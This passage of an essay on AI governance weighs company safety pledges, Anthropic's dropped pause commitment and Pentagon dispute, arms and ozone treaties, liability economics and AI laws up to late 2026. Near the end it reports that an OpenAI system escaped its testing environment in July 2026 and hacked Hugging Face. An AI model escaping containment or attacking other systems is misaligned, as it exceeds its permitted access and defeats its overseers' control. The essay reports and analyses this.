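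Microsoft has since refused a customer on ethical grounds. In September 2025 it cut off an Israeli military unit from some of its cloud and AI services, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls made by Palestinians. Brad Smith, the Microsoft president who had signed the Rome Call, announced the decision. But he cited the company's terms of service, and employees had been protesting for months, so the Rome Call may not have influenced the decision.

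### OpenAI's computing power and Google's weapons pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people, over four years. Computing power is one of an AI company's largest expenses, and chips used for safety research can't be used for the next product. In May 2024 Fortune magazine reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team doing this research had never received anything close to a fifth and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had disbanded the team earlier that month, after its two leaders left.

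Google kept its best-known promise for longer. Its 2018 principles included a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which covered weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) traces the principles to the outcry over Project Maven. Google said at the time that it would still help armed forces with things like cybersecurity and training.

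The pledge may have cost Google a large contract. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, and it might well have lost to Amazon or Microsoft anyway.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI uses it had ruled out, which included weapons and surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that Google's chief executive had attended President Trump's inauguration just weeks earlier. The Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported that Google replaced the list with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". NYU Stern's *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights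 Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights almost meaningless, because Google had gone from ruling out certain technologies to promising due diligence.

Love, Solon and Alba (2025) report in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that when they asked for an explanation, a Google spokesperson sent them a company blog post. In the post, two senior executives described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They also argued that companies that share democratic values should work with governments on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

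If democratic countries are going to use AI in their armed forces, they may be better off with a careful supplier. But Google could have made that argument in 2018, so it doesn't explain why the company changed its mind in 2025.

By then, OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses, in January 2024, and Meta and Anthropic had made their models available to American defence agencies that November. As more rivals took military work, Google lost more business by keeping its pledge, and the pledge kept less AI from the Pentagon. Google's employees had also lost some of their power to object. Thousands had signed the Maven letter in 2018 without losing their jobs, but in April 2024 the company fired about 50 people after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

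### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a far more demanding promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to stop training its models if they were about to reach a level for which it didn't have the safeguards ready. It also promised to test for danger every time the effective computing power used to train a model grew fourfold, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop training.

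This was close to a moral commitment in the strict sense, since it was meant to hold whatever rivals did. Anthropic said in a footnote that it would not excuse a dangerous model because other companies' models were dangerous too. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state's reckless AI development being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. Anthropic could also amend the policy with its board's approval.

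Anthropic then loosened the promise in stages. In October 2024, according to Williams and Freund, it widened the exception so that it might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025 it decided that its next level of security needn't protect against sophisticated insiders, and it began applying that level to its models the same month. It said that few employees could steal a model, and that the misuse it feared would require many people to have access to an unguarded one. That may be correct, but it looks suspicious to redefine a standard just before having to meet it.

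Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Anthropic also says the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so this was not yet a severe test of whether it would keep a costly promise.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It gave a fuller explanation in its own announcement:

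- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
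- A single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later levels would require. The research organisation RAND had judged that its highest standard of security against theft was "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

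The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic, which had made one of the most ambitious voluntary promises, was now raising essentially the same objection to such promises as Fauchet.

Anthropic has kept its existing safeguards and says it will maintain them whatever its rivals do. It has turned the stronger safeguards it once planned into recommendations for the whole industry. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months.

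It still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when a company would lose the most by pausing and the danger would probably be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to. In the game between two companies, it has moved from holding back regardless of what its rival does to holding back only when it is confident about its rival.

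thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, but came to think that dropping a promise openly was better than keeping one that the company wouldn't have honoured. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause. They still worry that it is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also argue that if Anthropic believes the problem is one of collective action, it should campaign harder for regulation.

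Anthropic withdrew the commitments it expected to be ruinous but kept the safeguards it could sustain. It says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals continue, has not arisen, so it didn't break its promise by continuing when it should have paused. But people make promises like this to bind themselves before they are tempted, and Anthropic released itself as the temptation approached.

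### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

On the same day that Anthropic published its revised policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told it to give up two other limits. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the early part of this sequence from a later court opinion:

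| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Hegseth tells officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts |
| 24 February | He gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept such terms |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | He formally declares Claude a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 27 August | A federal judge in California rules against the Pentagon |
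| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington rules for the Pentagon in a parallel case |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear that case |

The designation was a much heavier penalty than losing the contract, because it also stopped defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force the company to cooperate. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

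The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it noted was illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement. It objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. This position has a good democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a government but not a company's board. Pope Leo had a similar concern when he opposed letting only a few people set the morality for AI.

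Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought they might one day be necessary for national defence, but that current models weren't reliable enough to control them, so that limit could lapse as the technology improves, even if Anthropic's values stay the same.

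Anthropic's rivals were willing to do the work. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified systems, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and after criticism it strengthened the wording on surveillance a few days later. But it had accepted a clause allowing use for all lawful purposes, so critics doubted that its limits added much to existing law.

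By September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That was about a month after the 180-day deadline, which suggests that Claude was somewhat hard to replace. But the Pentagon did find replacements, as it had after Google left Project Maven.

The courts have disagreed because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. In August the California judge, Rita Lin, called the measures "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She found that they violated the company's right to free speech and that the company had not received a fair process, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander 2026).

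The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. By this reasoning, the more convincing a company's principled refusals are, the more reason a customer has to worry that it will refuse at a critical moment.

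Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

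It is hard to say how much the refusal cost Anthropic. The company's annual revenue was running at about $14 billion in February, and the whole $200 million contract was worth less than 2% of that. Anthropic told the courts that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, though it had a reason to give a high figure. The dispute also brought in new customers, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in the US App Store. Still, Anthropic knew when it refused that the government was threatening to punish it, and it couldn't be sure of public support.

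This case comes close to passing all four tests for restraint by values alone. Anthropic could have agreed, it stood to gain from agreeing, and no law would have penalised it for doing so. The government penalised it for refusing. The main doubt is about its motives, because the limit on weapons rested partly on a technical judgement, and a reputation for principle helps a company that markets itself as the safe choice. But the commitment restrained only Anthropic, so the Pentagon can still buy AI from other companies and use it for any purpose it considers lawful.

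Two differences may explain why Anthropic dropped one promise and kept another in the same week. Refusing the Pentagon put part of its business at risk, while a long pause could have made it lose its place among the leading developers. A refusal is also much easier to judge. Anyone can see whether a company signed a contract, but experts can argue for months about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and the company can usually find a respectable reason to think it hasn't.

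### Promises that depend on rivals

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has made its promises conditional. In April 2025 it said that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. A conditional promise protects a company from losing ground to less scrupulous competitors, which was Hardin's worry about conscience. It is also easier to keep, because the company never has to hold back alone. But if every company promises to hold back only if the others do, they can all race ahead without breaking their word. To prevent this, one company has to hold back first, or they all have to commit together.

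On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an attempt at a joint commitment. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A signer can refuse outside testing without breaking the promise if it decides the testing isn't appropriate, so a company gives up little by signing, even if its rivals don't sign.

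Three weeks later, on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more ambitious proposal, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

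That last statement doesn't depend on what rivals do, and keeping it could require a larger sacrifice from OpenAI than any other promise in this section. But it doesn't specify who would decide that people were losing control, or what evidence would be enough. The limits are more specific, but they don't restrain any company until the companies agree on them. OpenAI therefore gives up little by proposing them, although it would give up a great deal if its rivals accepted and it kept its word.

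An agreement of this kind needs a metric, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it has tended to fall as models have become more capable. But language models became better than people at predicting the next word years ago, so perplexity alone can't show how far a model exceeds people at anything more important.

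On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, so he didn't reject the idea of an agreement, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily manipulate it. He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. A company could then keep its models' perplexity above the limit while the models became much better at writing software or planning an attack.

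Kaplan's company, like OpenAI, has an interest in which measure the industry chooses, because any such limit would bind it. But his objection seems right, and it applies to most single measures. The choice of measure is especially important under Anthropic's present policy, because the company promises to hold back only if it has strong evidence about its competitors. A number that each company calculates for its own unreleased models isn't strong evidence unless somebody else can check it.

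## Do treaties, regulation and liability restrain technology better?

A treaty or law can require the outside checks that AI companies' promises lack. But some states have signed treaties and secretly broken them, and others have joined bans on weapons they had already given up. We should therefore test treaties and laws much as we tested values, by asking whether the actor stood to gain from the technology and held back because of the rule.

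### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. No treaty obliged him to do this. Biologists such as Matthew Meselson of Harvard had campaigned against the weapons, so conscience had some influence. But Nixon didn't expect to need them. Military planners considered them slow and unpredictable, and he told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

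The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The convention also has no inspectors who could have gathered evidence against the Soviet Union.

The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its germ weapons programme. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992.

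Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans were running a secret programme too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited American sites and found no sign of one. Inspections can therefore allow an honest state to show that it is holding back, as well as expose a dishonest one.

Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors wouldn't reliably catch cheats, since a factory can use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons, and that they might expose companies' secrets. (Inspectors can't always stop a determined cheat either, as Syria showed with chemical weapons.)

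It is hard to name a weapons programme that the Biological Weapons Convention ended in its first twenty years. The United States had stopped its programme before the treaty existed, and the Soviet Union continued its own despite it. The treaty may have discouraged other countries by making these weapons more disreputable, but that effect would have come from a norm rather than from legal enforcement.

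### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Worldwide production dipped, then rose again in the 1980s as other uses grew.

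In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later decided to phase them out. Members agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty and to stop importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. From 1990, rich members paid poorer ones for the extra cost of switching to substitutes.

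The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the Montreal Protocol's trade measures turned a problem of enforcement into one of coordination. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 2 units, and staying outside the treaty costs it 0.1 units of lost trade for each member. With 10 members, staying out costs only 1 unit, so the country stays out. With 30 members, it costs 3, so the country joins, which raises the cost of staying out for the next country. The treaty therefore needed a large group to start with, and it came into force only after countries accounting for two thirds of the world's CFC use had ratified it.

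Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol. Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, and a UN-backed scientific panel expects ozone over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level around 2066.

Scientists can also detect cheating from a distance. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

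The Montreal Protocol has the best record of any treaty on a useful technology, but the temptation to keep using CFCs was fairly small. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer. Even if the United States, the biggest user, had cut CFCs alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion, so it wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell the substitutes.

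### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

States had much more reason to want nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and today nine countries have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

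The treaty is only partly responsible for the low number of nuclear-armed states. Many members never wanted a bomb, and others relied on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan began secret weapons work in the 1970s, but the United States, which both depended on for their defence, pressed them to stop. Still, the treaty gave inspectors a right to visit nuclear sites, and members gave them wider powers after Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until 1991. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have not agreed to give inspectors comparable powers.

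Treaties also tend to arrive late, whereas people can at least act on conscience without waiting for international agreement. Kühn (2019), in *Can We Still Regulate Emerging Technologies?*, points out that countries took almost 25 years to agree on global rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that almost 50 years passed between the first long-range rockets and an arrangement controlling missile technology.

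### Nuclear power and human challenge trials

National regulation has restrained some technologies more firmly than any treaty except perhaps the Montreal Protocol. Italy's ban closed its nuclear industry. AI Impacts attributes a tenfold increase in the cost of American nuclear plants to safety rules. Some researchers doubt that the rules explain all of the increase, and also blame falling productivity at building sites and design changes made partway through construction.

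Public opinion did much to create these rules and now makes breaking them disgraceful. AI Impacts concludes that norms discourage a technology most strongly when combined with enforceable regulation. Its example is Pfizer, which could have defied regulators and medical ethics by infecting volunteers to test its covid vaccine. AI Impacts thinks the company would have faced much more than a fine, because doctors and researchers would have turned against it, and that it might not have survived.

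This combination probably works because the rule and the norm offset each other's weaknesses. A regulation specifies how thick a nuclear plant's walls must be, which a general norm that plants should be safe does not. A small fine might not worry a rich company, but its customers and staff may be appalled that it broke a safety law. Similarly, the biologists' precautions after Asilomar gained strength once laboratories could lose their grants for ignoring them.

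Rules can also block technologies that would do more good than harm. Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including accidents. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing one with coal would kill roughly 200 people a year. Modern filters would lower the toll, but it would still be far above the reactor's. AI Impacts thinks limits on nuclear power have sometimes cost a country thousands of lives a year.

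Human challenge trials, which infect volunteers on purpose, are another example. They are faster than ordinary vaccine trials, in which researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait for some to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, saving many thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars.

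Scientists had run at least 60 challenge trials on 25 germs between 1970 and 2018, and more than 38,000 people offered to take part in one for covid through the campaign group 1Day Sooner. But the first covid challenge trial didn't begin until early 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines. None of its 36 young volunteers became seriously ill. In 2020 doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who fell badly ill, and results from healthy young adults might not have applied to the elderly. The review boards therefore had reason to be cautious, but the potential benefits were enormous.

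AI Impacts suggests that regulators are overcautious because people blame them more for approving something harmful than for blocking something useful. If a volunteer dies in a trial, people blame the regulator that approved it, but the families of people who died waiting for a vaccine rarely blame the regulator that refused a trial. This bias would be useful for a technology that might cause an irreversible catastrophe and harmful for one that is merely unfamiliar. Regulators have to decide which kind they are dealing with before they have much evidence.

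### Making a firm pay for harm

Liability leaves the decision to the firm but makes it pay for any harm that results. Suppose a firm can earn $10 million from a product that has a 5% chance of causing an accident with $300 million of damage. On average, the product does $15 million of harm to other people. A $4 million safeguard would lower the chance of an accident to 1% and the average harm to $3 million.

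| Company's situation | Expected profit without safeguard | Expected profit with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $10 million | $6 million |
| Pays for all harm | −$5 million | $3 million |
| Has only $50 million to pay with | $7.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Victims can trace the harm to it one time in four | $6.25 million | $5.25 million |

Without liability, the company skips the safeguard because other people suffer the harm. If it must pay for all the harm, it buys the safeguard, even if its managers don't care about the victims. The last two rows show how liability can fail. A company with $50 million can't lose more than that, so it treats a $300 million accident as a $50 million one. In the final row, the company has enough money to pay but expects to escape three quarters of the lawsuits.

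Victims can't always trace the damage to the company, but courts could make up for this by making it pay four times the damage when they do. That wouldn't help against a company that can't pay for the damage even once. A government could instead require the company to insure itself for the full $300 million. A careful insurer would then charge it more if it skipped the safeguard.

The legal economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gave four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation:

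1. If firms understand their risks better than regulators do, liability is preferable, because it lets the better-informed party choose the precautions.
2. If a firm might cause more harm than it can pay for, regulation is preferable.
3. If a firm might escape a lawsuit, regulation is again preferable. This can happen when the harm appears years later, is spread thinly over many people, or could have come from several firms.
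4. Liability is usually cheaper to administer, since courts act only after harm occurs, while regulators have to supervise careful firms as well as careless ones.

Shavell thought societies should often use both regulation and liability. Japan used both for nuclear power, but the 2011 Fukushima disaster still cost more than the plant's operator, TEPCO, could pay. Japanese law made TEPCO liable without limit, but the government had to take over the company to keep it from collapsing, and in 2016 it estimated the total cost at about $190 billion. TEPCO's shareholders could lose only what they had invested, however large the disaster.

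Shavell's considerations conflict for advanced AI. AI companies know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability. But an engineered epidemic could do more damage than any company or insurer could pay for, and if an accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that courts make companies pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. A company would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had money and the courts still existed. Judges would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that didn't happen, which they have little practice doing.

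Liability might also weaken managers' consciences if they came to see damages as the price of an accident, as the day-care parents may have come to see their fine as the price of being late. This is less of a worry with large companies, which already put a price on most of their risks.

### Britain and the slave trade

People who ask for costly rules often have moral or religious reasons. Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807 is the best-documented case. The trade was a business, not a technology, but abolitionists faced the same objection that rivals would take over.

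British abolitionists began with voluntary restraint. In 1791, after Parliament rejected abolition, perhaps 300,000 people stopped buying slave-grown sugar. The boycott made the cause more popular, but British ships went on carrying captives in very large numbers throughout the 1790s. The 1807 act banned the trade and fined offenders £100 for each captive. Some traders treated the fine as a business expense, so in 1811 Parliament made slave trading a crime punishable by up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony.

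Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimate in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. The annual cost is close to the 2% that NATO long asked its members to spend on their armed forces. Most of it was lost business for Britain's sugar colonies, which had been producing more than half of Europe's sugar. The estimate depends on how much those colonies would otherwise have grown, but even half that amount would be a large sum to give up for strangers.

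Kaufmann and Pape credit abolition to a fairly small religious movement. Many of its members were Protestants who thought the slave trade was a national sin for which God might punish Britain. The movement wasn't a majority, but the parties in Parliament were evenly matched, so politicians had to bargain for its support. Abolition by law therefore needed far fewer committed people than voluntary restraint would have.

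Britain's 1807 law couldn't stop foreign ships, and slave traders took roughly 3 million more people from Africa after it passed. Britain paid Portugal and Spain to sign treaties against the trade, and its navy captured some 1,600 slave ships. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships, and Brazil, by then the largest buyer, finally enforced a ban. The Atlantic trade ended in the 1860s. Moral conviction had become British law within about twenty years, but other countries took another sixty to follow, even under pressure from the world's strongest navy.

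The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998) describe a more peaceful route in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. Activists, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade a few governments. Once about a third of states have accepted the norm, including some that matter most to the issue, it reaches a tipping point. Other governments then join quickly, often to be seen as respectable. Eventually people take the norm for granted, and officials and professionals follow it out of habit. Finnemore and Sikkink think a norm usually needs specific international rules before it reaches the tipping point, because rules make clear what counts as a violation.

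By May 1997 about 60 states supported a ban on landmines, and that December more than 120 signed one. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving because they feared Russia. Fear of a rival can undo a treaty just as it can undo a promise.

### AI law in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest binding rules on AI. Its AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs, in August 2025, and enforcement started a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's February revenue rate of $14 billion a year, 3% would be $420 million.

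In mid-2026 the EU also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did so partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had twice missed their deadlines. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that supporters of the changes also cited Europe's competitiveness. She thinks the act overregulates and that the EU only bought itself time. Competitive pressure affects legislators as well as companies, but legislators have to vote publicly to postpone a law, whereas Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to drop its promise to pause.

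In the United States, three states have passed laws on the most advanced models. The accounting firm KPMG explains that all three require developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state:

| State | Main rules take effect | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | $1 million |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million if repeated |
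| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | $3 million |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the first two sets of penalties. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But its legislators amended the bill to say that it gives private citizens no right to sue, the Daily Herald reported, so only the state's attorney general can seek penalties.

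These fines are tiny for the companies concerned. A company with revenue of $14 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than 40 minutes. If it expected to gain $100 million by breaking the rule once, a $3 million fine wouldn't deter it even if it were sure to be fined, though the bad publicity might.

The laws are meant partly to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. This makes sense when regulators know much less than companies, as Shavell recognised. But the law has gaps, and *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't apply when an OpenAI system escaped from its testing environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. California's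 governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) found that legislators had also given up liability provisions in SB 53 after the industry lobbied against them.

Congress has considered national rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. A Senate draft from September would have gone further in overriding state laws, but it would also have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In November, Ziosi still described the federal government as grappling with these questions.

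So far, Washington has produced another voluntary pledge. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord that he called "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* confirms that nobody can enforce the accord in court. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, which is how some earlier norms became binding.

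### Can anyone enforce the earlier promises?

The new laws make some company promises enforceable, but not the best-known ones. California requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework and can fine it for failing to. However, a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not require any company to keep such a promise. Courts cannot enforce the commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 or at Seoul in 2024 as agreements in their own right.

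Companies seem to be adapting to the state laws. The law firm Crowell & Moring points to a voluntary framework that a developer wrote to match all three states' requirements.

Older laws may prove more important. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. He alleges that the company's promises about safety were deceptive and that its practices are a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments, which is close to the economist's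 argument for liability.

OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it had published reports and strengthened its safeguards since the hack. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say its chatbot did to users. No court has yet decided whether these old laws apply.

If Bonta wins on deception, companies will have to take their public promises more seriously. But a deception claim works only against a company that has promised something, so lawyers might advise other companies to promise less. Nuisance and product liability apply whatever a company has said. EU countries were due to apply a new directive from 9 December 2026 that makes producers of defective software, including AI, liable for injuries and some other losses. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

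No treaty limits how capable AI may become. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers of these technologies to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He also wants a binding agreement on autonomous weapons and common methods for verifying risks.

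Agreeing an AI treaty within a year would be extremely fast. Even the Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer. Inspectors would also have a harder job with data centres than with nuclear reactors because, as AI Impacts notes, a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

The country in the lead also has the least reason to agree. The United States and China decided in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he hadn't wanted to cooperate much with China, "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" Trade measures helped bring reluctant countries into the Montreal Protocol, and an AI treaty could try something similar with the advanced chips that developers need. But American companies design most of those chips, so other countries would struggle to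 put that kind of pressure on the United States.
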